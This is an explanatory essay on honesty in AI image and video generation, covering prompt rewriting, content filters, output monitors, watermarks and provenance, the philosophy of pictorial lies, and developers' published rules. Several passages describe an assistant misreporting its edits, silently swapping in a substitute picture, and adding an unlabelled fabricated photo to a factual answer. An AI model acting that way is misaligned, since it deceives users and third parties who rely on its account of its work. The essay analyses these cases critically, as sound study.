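# Can AI systems be trained to be honest about the images and video they generate?

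## How does an AI system make a picture, and where could honesty come in?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description, sometimes together with existing pictures, into a new picture. Video generators do the same for moving images. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Many of these pictures pass for photographs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study whose participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, which the paper describes as near chance.

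A picture that passes for a photograph can mislead people about what happened or what something looks like. One common response is to mark the file so that software or a viewer can later tell that a machine made it. Another is to train the models to behave honestly (model-level honesty), for instance by saying that a picture is synthetic or by refusing to fake a real event. Developers already train language models not to state falsehoods and to admit when they are unsure. It is less obvious how to do this for pictures, partly because a picture doesn't state things the way a sentence does, and partly because what people call "the AI" is usually several programs working in a row.

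The generator is the model that produces the image or video. The assistant is the language model that talks with the user and passes requests to the generator, though in some products a single network serves as both. The system is the whole product: the assistant, the generator, the filters and the software that marks the file. OpenAI has documented its system thoroughly enough to trace a request from start to finish, though other companies' systems differ in the details.

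### The assistant and the first check

A request for a picture reaches the assistant first. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, includes sample code that requests a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The code sends the request to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which then calls a separately named generator, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst.

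The generator may not receive those words. According to a companion guide with the same title, OpenAI's *Image generation*, the assistant automatically revises the prompt to get a better result. The original sentence does not specify which animal has the scarf. In the revised prompt, the otter is wearing it, and both animals are "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style", details the user did not request.

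This does no harm when the picture is of a cat and an otter. But if the user asks for a certain street after last night's flood, the assistant could decide in the same step how deep the water was and how many cars it carried off. To be honest here, the assistant could ask the user when a choice matters, look up the facts, or at least say afterwards what it added. The assistant is the component to train, and existing methods for training language models apply because its work here consists of words. Some products can already look things up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request and can search the web before the system draws anything.

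Products differ in how much of the rewriting they let people see. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to the programmer in a field of the response, but the programmer's app may not show it to the person who typed the request. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for Imagen, Google's earlier family of generators. The tool added detail by default, but it returned the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. Google has since shut down the Imagen service, on 30 June 2026 according to the software documentation site cljdoc.

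A check may stop the request before it reaches the generator. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI uses a language model to compare the request with its content policy and refuses requests that break it. Such a check could serve honesty by refusing to help fabricate a scene of a real event, which means training the assistant, or whatever model does the checking, to recognise such a request. The system could also be truthful about the refusal itself. When OpenAI's filters block a request, the programmer may learn the stage at which this happened and a broad category, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI advises most apps to keep the main message to the end user generic. The user then learns little about what the system did, though a precise explanation can help someone get round the filter.

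OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn a request that violates policy into a safe one and draw that instead. The user then gets a picture of something other than what they requested, and OpenAI does not say in the system card whether the assistant tells them about the change.

### How the generator produces pixels

Many generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to an existing picture and have a neural network predict that noise from the noisy picture and a text description. Training reduces the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the network's prediction of it, xₜ is the picture at noise level t, and c is the description. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until an image remains.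 According to the documentation of Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, more steps give a better picture but take proportionally longer. The documentation also describes a setting that controls how literally the model follows the prompt, where values of 7 to 10 keep the result close to the wording and values of 1 to 3 allow more variation. The network fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with something typical of the pictures it was trained on.

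Other generators are part of a multimodal model, which handles both text and images. OpenAI took this approach in March 2025 with GPT-4o. It trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, according to its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). In *Truly multimodal*, the blogger tulip4attoo quotes OpenAI's statement that its older DALL-E was a diffusion model, whereas GPT-4o generates images autoregressively. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece and conditions each piece on those before it, as a language model does with words. The probability of a whole picture given the prompt c is the product of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c) over all its pieces xᵢ. The pieces are image tokens, numerical codes that the system then turns into pixels. For its generators before GPT-Image-2, OpenAI lists 4,160 tokens for a high-quality picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels,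 or about 250 pixels per token, and 272 tokens for a low-quality one.

This difference affects whether training a model to be honest in words can also change its pictures. A sample picture in OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement shows a whiteboard with OpenAI's notes on modelling text, pixels and sound in one network. The notes list a "unified post-training stack" among the advantages. Post-training is the stage when developers shape a model's behaviour, after it has learned from raw data. If one network produces both text and pictures, training it to be honest in words might carry over to its pictures, though habits learned in one medium need not appear in another. If the assistant and the generator are separate models, as the names in OpenAI's current guide suggest, honesty training for the assistant doesn't change the generator.

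In both designs, the basic training rewards likeness to existing pictures, and no term in either formula depends on whether the scene took place. A sample prompt in the GPT-4o announcement asks for a photorealistic farmers' market in Toronto on a Saturday in the summer of 2006, in the style of a digital camera photo from that year, with a timestamp like the one on a printed photo. The generator produces the timestamp the same way it produces the rest of the picture.

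For a component that only draws, honesty might mean leaving out cues that make a picture look like a record, such as an invented date, or rendering the parts it has no information about differently from the parts it has. Currently, a face in the crowd that nobody described can come out as sharp as the foreground smoothie that the prompt described in detail. Changing this would require training the generator itself towards some goal besides likeness.

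### The finished picture and its marks

After the generator finishes, a monitor checks the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's monitor is another multimodal model, which the company trains to reason about content policy and the intent of a prompt. It can block the picture even if the request passed the earlier check.

Because the monitor processes the actual pixels, it is well placed to compare the picture with the user's request or with what is known about the event depicted. This is a different task from enforcing a policy on violence or sexual content. A monitor that catches a gruesome picture may well pass a calm but entirely inaccurate picture of a real town square. To catch that inaccuracy, it would need training for that purpose and a source of facts to check against.

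The system then adds signals of origin disclosure, the general term for anything that tells people or software that AI made or altered a picture. There are three main kinds:

- A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or frames, which people cannot see and a matching detector can read.
- Content Credentials are a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, which software attaches to the file under an open standard called C2PA.
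- A visible label is a notice that a viewer can see on the picture or beside it.

OpenAI puts two hidden marks on supported pictures, Content Credentials and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. According to its help pages, it also adds a label, which it calls a "visible watermark", when the user asks for one in the prompt. The hidden marks require no honesty training, because software can apply them to every file regardless of how the assistant behaves. A casual viewer would notice only the label, which depends on the user wanting it and the model following the instruction. Honesty training could teach an assistant to offer a label, or to add one unasked when a picture looks like news.

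After that the file moves to social networks, messaging apps and news sites that the developer does not control. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that signed records can disappear when a platform processes an upload or someone takes a screenshot. Watermarks survive some changes better than others. The assistant's own words are even less likely to stay with the picture. If it told the user that the flooded street was invented, that statement remains in the conversation when the picture is shared, perhaps under someone else's caption. The assistant's honesty therefore reaches later viewers only if something in the picture or the file carries the disclosure. People can also download some models and run them on their own machines, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider's refusal rules and usage logs do not carry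 over when they do.

### Four things that "honest" can refer to

A request goes through so many steps that the question of whether the system was honest has no single answer. The question can be about four separate things.

Origin is whether the picture came from a camera, a generator, or a mixture of the two. Truth is whether the picture shows things as they are. Certainty is whether a viewer can tell which details rest on information and which the generator filled in. The system's account of what it did is what the assistant tells the user about its work, including whether it rewrote the prompt, what it looked up, and which parts of an uploaded photograph it altered.

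Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a photograph of a bridge that opened in April 2026, and the system does not search the web. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2025 and notes that it cannot accurately draw later events without a live search. The generator produces a suspension bridge with two towers, but the real one has three. The file carries valid Content Credentials that name OpenAI's tool, so the system passes on origin. It fails on truth because the picture is wrong, and on certainty because the invented cables look as sharp as the river below them. If the assistant writes "Here is the new bridge", its account fails too. If it writes that it had no information about the finished bridge and made up the design, its account is honest, though the picture is still wrong.

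A generated picture can also be accurate without disclosing its origin. For example, it may show a famous building correctly in every respect but lose its signed record and watermark before it reaches the viewer, who takes it for a photograph. OpenAI likewise says that its own marks do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or "presented in the correct context".

An assistant can describe a picture wrongly without intending to mislead, because it may not have good information about what the generator did. When GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI acknowledged that editing one part of a picture could unintentionally change others, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI integrates image generation with GPT-4o for visuals*. An assistant that said "I only changed the sky" might have been describing its instruction rather than the result. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 keeps more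 of the original details when it edits, which makes such a statement more likely to be right, but the assistant would still have to compare the two pictures to know.

Truth is the most awkward of the four, because a picture can be false without anyone being dishonest. The picture of the two-towered bridge would be fine on the cover of a novel, but it misleads when someone presents it as a record of the real bridge. Standards of honesty for language models mostly concern sincere assertions, which are claims a speaker puts forward as true in their own voice.

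## Can a generated picture be a lie?

To apply those standards to pictures, we need to know whether a picture can assert anything, and who would be asserting it. Take an invented hospital, Eastmere General, and suppose four people ask an AI system for a photorealistic image of it standing in a metre of floodwater on 14 October 2026. No such flood took place. One person is making a film, one is planning an emergency drill, one wants the picture for a news post, and one gives no reason. The system could send all four the same file.

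### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers usually treat lying as narrower than deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else while believing it to be false and intending the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but by the traditional definition the prisoner still lied.

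Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without making a statement, for example by packing a bag in plain view so that a thief thinks the house will be empty. A person can also deceive by saying something true. A woman whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week can answer truthfully that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, and leave out that they had a date last night. The deceiver doesn't have to address the person being deceived. Two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone can deceive the agents by mentioning a false meeting time to each other. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone actually end up with the false belief.

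If the person with the news post writes "Eastmere General this morning" above the picture, the caption is a lie and the picture is false evidence for it. People disagree about whether posting the picture without words is also a lie.

### Can a picture lie without a caption?

The traditional answer is no, because lying requires making a statement, and making a statement requires conventional signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a restroom door, where the word "WOMEN" has its meaning by convention, whereas a figure in a triangular dress works by resemblance. A photorealistic picture of a flooded hospital also works by resemblance. On this view, posting it may deceive many people but is not a lie, just as wearing a wig or faking a limp can mislead without being a lie.

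Pictures and sentences can both be used without claiming that anything happened. The same picture of a flood can appear in a film or a news feed, and nothing in its pixels commits anyone to the flood having happened. Likewise, "The hospital flooded on 14 October" is harmless in a novel and a lie in a false news report. If a sentence can be a lie once someone uses it to make a claim, we need some further reason to say that a picture can't.

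In *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019), the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues that pictures can be lies. On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper *The Mirror* ran a doctored front-page photo showing Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed facing each other, about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing a different direction.

Viebahn's main argument concerns deniability. Suppose Bert plans to go to a party after his shift and wants to hide this from Anne. If he tells her "I have to work late", he can later insist, pedantically but correctly, that he never said he wasn't going to the party. He couldn't truthfully say that if he had told her "I'm not going". Viebahn thinks that printing the photo was like this second statement, because *The Mirror* thereby claimed that the couple had faced each other and could not truthfully have denied claiming this.

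The distinction between lying and misleading also seems to apply to photographs. Suppose that, during a storm, someone posts a genuine photo of Eastmere's car park flooded by a burst pipe and lets people conclude that the river has reached the wards. They can say that they only showed the car park. Someone who posts the generated picture of the flooded hospital has no such defence. Viebahn therefore defines lying as intentionally committing oneself, through an act of communication, to something one believes to be false. People can do this with photographs as well as words. *Photographic Deception* (Bátori, 2015) similarly extends the theory of speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as asserting or promising) to pictures.

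In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 participants to judge cases of insincere communication with words and with pictures. The results indicated that ordinary usage of "lie" allows for pictorial lies. The finding matters because both sides of the debate agree that a definition of lying should fit ordinary usage. But it isn't decisive, because people also use "lie" loosely for almost any insincere act, and a participant using it that way could call a picture a lie without rejecting the traditional definition.

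I think Viebahn's view is the more plausible one for pictures that pass for photographs, because people rely on photographs differently from other pictures. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes Rini seeing an 1857 painting of a temple in Sicily and feeling that something was wrong with it. A photograph of the same ruins showed that the painter had chosen a viewing angle that doesn't exist. Drawing on earlier work in the philosophy of photography, Rini argues that people treat a painting as testimony, which is only as good as the painter's skill and honesty, but treat a photograph more like seeing the thing for themselves. Someone who presents a generated picture as a record takes advantage of the trust people place in photographs.

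This trust could fade. The philosopher Don Fallis, quoted in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), argues that if convincing fakes become cheap and easy to make, photographs and videos will be "no more evidential" than a drawing. Lying with a picture would be no harder, though, because viewers who could no longer rely on the camera would have to rely on the word of whoever showed them the picture, and showing it would become more like making a statement. Habgood-Coote (2023) is less worried than Rini or Fallis, and argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that social norms have an important role in what people can learn from recordings. If that is right, passing off a fake as a record breaks a norm that other people depend on, which is much of what makes lying wrong.

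### Who would be doing the lying?

It is less clear whether an AI system itself can lie. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those who interact with it can sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice whose participants must be answerable to its norms. Language models with only initial training fail the first requirement. Models further trained for correctness may meet it but fail the second. An image generator whose training rewards likeness to existing pictures seems to fail both.

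Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions", which the system produces on a person's behalf. On this view, the picture in the news post is an assertion by the person who posts it. *Chatting with Bots* instead proposes a middle category, treating chatbots as "proto-assertors". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions the common practice of holding a chatbot's owner responsible for its words. It argues that the commitments people make in speech are directed at particular other speakers, so a company outside the conversation may be a poor substitute for a speaker in it.

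A developer can train a system without settling this, by asking what an honest person would do in the system's place and training for that. The same approach works even if a generator has no beliefs, and so can't believe that its picture is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a definition of deception that only requires the deceiver to lack the belief that the claim is true. Someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and convinces a friend that it is, has deceived the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A person in the system's place who passed off an invented flood as news would be deceiving people under that definition, whatever they believed about the hospital.

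### What Anthropic's constitution covers

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its AI model Claude, sets a standard of this kind. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. Deception here means trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

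The honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which speakers make in their own voice. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, a role-play, or even a lie, Claude can provide it without being dishonest, because the user knows what they are getting.

The constitution's examples of what Claude produces are essays, code and summaries, but the distinction extends naturally to pictures. When the film-maker asks for Eastmere General under water, both sides know the flood is made up, so the picture is performative. If the assistant then told the film-maker that the picture was based on reports of a real flood, that statement would be a sincere assertion and would be false.

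Askell and colleagues write that these principles concern only Claude's own assertions. Harm avoidance and Claude's broader values determine whether Claude should help someone else deceive. In discussing harm avoidance, they say they don't want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts or help people who are trying to do so. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

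Under these rules, Claude could refuse to make the picture for the news post because of the harm it might do, but not because it would be dishonest. The distinction matters because the constitution means honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, whereas avoiding harm involves weighing harms against benefits. Claude is supposed to consider how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, whether the material is freely available anyway, and whether Claude would be the direct cause. It weighs these against benefits such as creative and educational value. A fake picture of a flood at a hospital does badly on this test, because relatives may panic and ambulances may go elsewhere. A fake picture of a flood at a disused warehouse would mislead the people who believed it just as much, but it might pass because it would do less harm.

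### The argument that the system did nothing dishonest

The distinction between sincere and performative assertion suggests a simple argument about pictures made on request, which is stronger than anything in the constitution itself:

1. The user asked for the picture.
2. A user who asked for a picture knows that it is invented, so the picture doesn't deceive them.
3. Making a picture is dishonest only if it deceives the user.
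4. Therefore, making a picture on request is not dishonest.

The first premise is only partly true of the four people who want a picture of Eastmere General. They asked for a flooded hospital. If the assistant added two stranded ambulances and a collapsed entrance when it rewrote the prompt, they didn't ask for those details and may not realise that the system chose them.

The second premise is often true but sometimes badly wrong. A person whose mother is a patient at Eastmere might type "show me the hospital after the flood" and expect a real photograph, particularly if the assistant can search the web. Another user might know that a machine drew the picture but still assume that it had looked up how high the water rose. By the constitution's test, neither user has consented to the false belief. The system can usually fix this with a sentence saying that it made the picture up.

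The drill raises a harder problem about consent. If the planner announces the exercise, the staff know that the picture is fake, and a large label reading "EXERCISE" doesn't interfere with the drill. But a planner who wants to see how quickly people respond might send the picture without warning, and the staff would then believe for a while that their hospital had flooded. They may have consented to something like this by agreeing to surprise drills when they took the job, but a patient who sees the picture on a nurse's phone hasn't agreed to any of this.

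I think the third premise is wrong. It leaves out everyone who sees the picture without seeing the prompt, and those people are the intended audience of the news post. The FBI agents on the tapped phone line were not part of the conversation either, but the callers still deceived them. If the user tells the system that the picture is for a fake news report, their exchange can be completely candid even though its whole purpose is to deceive someone else.

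The user might still be the one deceiving people, not the system. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. On one definition of deception, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove it and Ben is convinced. He doesn't deceive Ben if he only gets him to read such a book by someone else, because a deceiver has to bring about the evidence. In the news post, the user has the intention and the system makes the evidence. A closer comparison would be a ghostwriter who writes the vampire book for Andrew, knowing what it is for. I doubt that many people would call the ghostwriter honest, even though he never tells Andrew anything false.

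A defender of the argument can narrow the third premise to cover only what the system asserts to the user. This is close to how Askell and colleagues use the word "honesty", and there are good reasons to use it that way. Claude can then help a novelist with a con man's dialogue, or help researchers build deceptive scenarios for safety tests, without weakening the rule against Claude telling lies. But the narrower argument shows only that the system didn't lie to the user. It doesn't show that making the picture was acceptable, and Askell and colleagues don't suggest that it does.

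### Is it the sharer's responsibility?

Even if the picture deceives third parties, one could argue that whoever shares it is responsible. That person chooses the caption and the audience, and often knows things that the system can't, such as whether the film exists. We don't usually blame the maker of a camera for a staged photograph. The idea of proxy assertion supports this argument because it makes the claim the user's own. The constitution also supports it to some extent, since it treats harm that occurs through another person's free choice as generally less bad than direct harm. In its example, a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar is less culpable than one who breaks into a house.

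A system that is less culpable than the person who shares its picture can still be partly to blame. Askell and colleagues say that even the teacher in this comparison may have behaved wrongly in some sense. How much blame the system bears depends largely on what it knew. A locksmith who hears a student name the house and the night of the burglary can't excuse himself by saying he only taught a class, and a user who asks for a fake news photo has told the system just as much.

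The reply also depends on the sharer knowing that the picture is fake. Suppose the film-maker posts the image of Eastmere General to show off the production design, and explains that in the post. A fan reposts it without the explanation, and a local resident who sees the repost sincerely warns the neighbours. Hundreds of people end up believing in the flood, though nobody has lied. Similarly, in May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake (an AI-made fake recording of a real person) in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. The party later said that it only meant to provoke discussion, but Rini reports that some commenters seem to have taken the video as real. The sharers may have been careless, but blaming them afterwards doesn't correct anyone's belief. A visible label on the picture might have done so, if it survived the reposting.

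The person who gave no reason for wanting the picture is the hardest of the four cases. Under the constitution, the system should consider the plausible reasons behind a request and how likely harm is given those reasons, while remembering that an unhelpful answer has downsides too. Most people who ask for a picture of a flooded hospital probably mean no harm. But this request combines a real institution, an exact date and a photographic finish, which together are much more useful to a forger than to most other people. A filmmaker can usually invent a hospital, and someone who just wants to see what a flood looks like doesn't need the date.

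An honest person in the system's position would probably not refuse outright. They might ask what the picture is for, offer to change the name on the building, or put a visible label on the picture. None of these would inconvenience an innocent user much. A user can lie in reply to the question and say that the picture is for a film. The user has then deceived the system as well as the eventual viewers, and the reply about the sharer's responsibility is at its strongest.

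### Satire, history, portraits and illustrations nobody asked for

Satire depends on the audience getting the joke. A picture of the health minister rowing through Eastmere's lobby in a top hat isn't presented as a record of a real event, and most viewers can tell. But when a satirical or symbolic picture looks plausible, some viewers may take it for a record. *Visual Concerns* discusses a *Time* magazine cover that combined images to comment on Trump's border policies, and asks whether all viewers understood that it was only a symbolic illustration. For a picture to be a performative assertion, both its maker and its viewers have to know that it is performative. That can't be guaranteed for a magazine with millions of readers, or for an AI system whose pictures may end up anywhere.

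For historical scenes, it matters whether a camera could have been there. A photorealistic picture of a medieval siege is unlikely to fool anyone about its origin, though it may well give them wrong ideas about the armour. But a grainy black-and-white picture of Eastmere General flooding in 1953 could easily pass for an archival photograph. This would be a problem even if the hospital did flood that year, because viewers would still think they were looking at a photograph of the flood, and they might take the height of the water or the faces at the windows as facts.

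A retouched portrait starts from a real photograph, and it misleads if the edits change something that matters for the picture's purpose. Removing a spot from a wedding picture misleads nobody about anything they care about, and guests more or less expect it. The same edit to a photograph that a doctor will use to examine the patient's skin removes what the doctor is looking for. *The Mirror*'s picture of Diana and Fayed was also a retouched photograph, and the edit changed the one fact that made it front-page news.

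In all of these cases, somebody asked for the picture. Suppose instead that a user asks an assistant whether the storm on 14 October affected Eastmere General. The assistant replies that it caused some flooding and, without being asked for a picture, generates a photorealistic one of the flooded entrance and includes it without a label. The first premise of the argument is now false, and nothing tells the user that the picture is invented. Because it appears in a sincere answer to a factual question, a reasonable user will take it as part of what the assistant is asserting. The constitution generally holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, and here the honesty norms themselves apply, because Claude is supposed never to create false impressions of the world in the user's mind. The assistant is also the only one who has presented the picture as a record,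 so there is no sharer to blame.

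## What do developers' published rules ask of their models?

The assistant that adds an unlabelled flood picture to a factual answer is being dishonest by the standard of Anthropic's constitution, because it gives the user a false impression. OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company released a new edition on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

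*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That definition isn't specific to pictures, but if we apply it to Eastmere General, the assistant should admit that it knows of no flood, that it generated the picture, and that it guessed the height of the water. An assistant that told the user all this would meet the definition even though the picture was false, and even if people who saw the picture later learned none of it.

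### Rules for the model, rules for users and product settings

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. Separate usage policies set out how people should use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. Monitoring, policy enforcement and product features are further layers of the product.

For the flood picture, a rule for the model might require it to tell the user that the flood is invented. A rule for users might forbid them to post the picture as news. A product setting might attach Content Credentials to every file. The model can break its rule if its training didn't work, while a user can deliberately break theirs after the picture has left the company's control. The setting doesn't depend on anyone following a rule, but it covers only files that pass through the product.

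The developer of an open-weight model can train rules into it before release, but anyone who downloads the model can train them out. The developer can still attach conditions to the download, but those are rules for users, and they are hard to enforce without usage logs.

OpenAI (2025) gave an example of how it divides responsibility between the model and the user in an earlier edition of the Spec (October 2025). If a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods, the assistant should answer, even though a thief could ask the same question. That is because OpenAI treats the thief's use as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and deals with it under its usage policies, for instance by acting against the account. But the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. By the same reasoning, the assistant could draw the flood for a film-maker, and OpenAI would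 handle any later misuse under its usage policies. A user who openly asks for a fake news photo is closer to someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting.

The Spec's instructions apply to the assistant. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI lists image generation as an example of a tool, a program that the assistant calls to do a particular job. The assistant is therefore responsible for deciding to call the generator, for the prompt it sends, and for what it tells the user about the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new edition adds a note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An assistant that must not produce something therefore can't have a generator produce it. The note creates no new prohibitions, so it affects a fake photograph only if another rule already forbids the assistant to make one.

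### Who can switch truthfulness off?

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a level of authority. In the 2025 edition, nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Instructions from the people who build apps on OpenAI's models come next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new edition.

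OpenAI treats truthfulness as a user-level default, so only an explicit instruction can override it. This matters for pictures because people often ask for a realistic style. "Make it look like a press photo" is an instruction about appearance. If truthfulness were only a guideline, the assistant might take that request as a cue to describe the result as a press photo. Because truthfulness is a user-level default, such a hint should not override it.

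OpenAI requires an explicit instruction so that any shift in the model's factual stance stays transparent. That works well when the person who gives the instruction also reads the answer. But an app's builders can also override user-level defaults, and the app's users may never see those instructions. The requirement also works less well for pictures, because a stranger who comes across one on a social network sees neither the instructions nor the conversation. The near-absolute honesty rule in Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover that stranger either.

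The 2025 edition is also relevant to the safe pictures that ChatGPT Images 2.0 substitutes when a request violates policy. OpenAI wrote in the Spec that the assistant should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction, with some exceptions for privileged information. An assistant following this rule would tell the user that it drew an ordinary rainy street because it couldn't draw what they asked for. OpenAI set a stricter rule for changes that local law requires, under which the assistant must say in each response what type of information it removed and why, and identify anything it added.

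### Should a visible label be the default?

A visible label can reach people who see a picture later, as well as the user who receives the assistant's disclosure. OpenAI lets users decide whether to add one. Its help page suggests including a sentence such as "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image" in the prompt, and OpenAI notes that visible marks may help viewers recognise a generated picture. According to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026), Google began letting users remove its visible watermarks in August 2026, but the invisible SynthID watermark stays in the file.

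Both companies therefore let people produce pictures without a visible label but keep a hidden signal in them. By default, OpenAI's pictures have no visible label, while the other company's have one that the user can remove.

The main argument for a label by default is that it helps with careless sharing, as when the fan reposts the film-maker's picture of Eastmere without the explanation. The neighbours can notice a label in the corner without a detector or a reason to be suspicious. A default label also makes it harder to believe someone who posts an unlabelled picture and claims that disclosure never occurred to them, because they first had to remove the label.

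A label also has drawbacks. A film-maker can't use a shot with a notice across the corner, and an advertiser or designer would have to pay for an unlabelled version or switch to another product. People who want to deceive will remove the label, cropping it out if the product doesn't let them turn it off, so the labels that remain will mostly be on pictures whose makers weren't trying to deceive anyone. Viewers who come to expect labels on generated pictures may trust an unlabelled fake more than they otherwise would. Someone could also paste a label onto a real photograph to discredit it.

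The label discloses only the content's origin, so an accurate diagram of a heart valve gets the same notice as an image of a flood that never happened. If the notice also appears on every cartoon, people may stop paying attention to it.

These drawbacks are greatest when the label is permanent and appears on everything. A removable label avoids most of the problems for film-makers. A system could apply it only to photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, places or events, which viewers are most likely to mistake for real photographs. The system would have to recognise such pictures, which is harder than labelling every file. It would make some mistakes, but a missing label on a picture of Eastmere would leave viewers no worse off than OpenAI's current default does. For these pictures, a label users can remove seems better than one they have to request. It won't stop a determined forger,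 and some jurisdictions legally require disclosure regardless of what the company prefers.

### Real people and events

Several rules in the 2025 edition affect pictures of real people and events, though OpenAI wrote them for the assistant's conduct in general. One root rule forbids content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. It permits political content for a broad audience if the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular group. The rule applies if a user wants to send a neighbour a fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, to turn him against the candidate. Its wording about targeting doesn't obviously cover posting the same photograph for the whole country to see, although that could mislead far more people. A separate rule against fabricating evidence would cover both uses.

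In that edition, the example closest to a fake photograph is a user asking how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI wants the assistant to decline and offer help with the underlying problem, such as by explaining how to appeal an insurer's decision. The user may well be entitled to the money, but the signature would still be a false record of what the doctor did.

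The same reasoning applies to someone whose cellar really flooded but who forgot to photograph it before pumping it out. A generated picture of the flooded cellar would be false evidence, even though the claim is true. The assistant could instead help the person list the damaged items, find receipts and photograph the marks on the walls. It could also draw a diagram of where the water stood, as long as the insurer could tell it was a diagram.

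Most requests don't have such a clear purpose. When a request is ambiguous and some reasonable interpretations are acceptable, the 2025 edition tells the assistant to assume the best intentions. This favours someone who asks for a picture of Eastmere General under water without giving a reason. In its 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or downstream use. With text, the assistant can often limit the damage by leaving out dangerous details, but a picture of a named hospital under water on a stated date can mislead people without any further detail.

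The October 2026 values give the assistant more reason to consider people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America, harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. An assistant could reasonably conclude that patients' relatives might see the flood picture, or that a newspaper wouldn't print an invented scene as a news photograph. Third parties' protection then comes mostly from concern about harm, as in Anthropic's constitution.

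### Uncertainty

The new Spec has detailed rules about uncertainty in the model's memory of a user. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes them, the model must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know whether it has. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for a user) pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

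These rules cover memory and context, not pictures, but a rule about pictures could be just as precise. It could forbid the assistant from saying it changed only the sky unless it had compared the two versions of the image. It could also require the assistant to separate the details the user specified from those it added when rewriting the prompt, and to ask before inventing an important detail, such as the number of towers on a real bridge.

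All of these would have the assistant express uncertainty in words. A user who received the flood picture with a note that the water level was a guess would be well informed, but the waterline in the picture would look as definite as it would without the note.

### How a written rule becomes training

A company has to turn its published document into training before the document changes a model's behaviour, and there are broadly three ways to do so. Suppose the rule is that when the assistant illustrates a factual answer with a photorealistic picture of a real place, it must say that the picture is generated.

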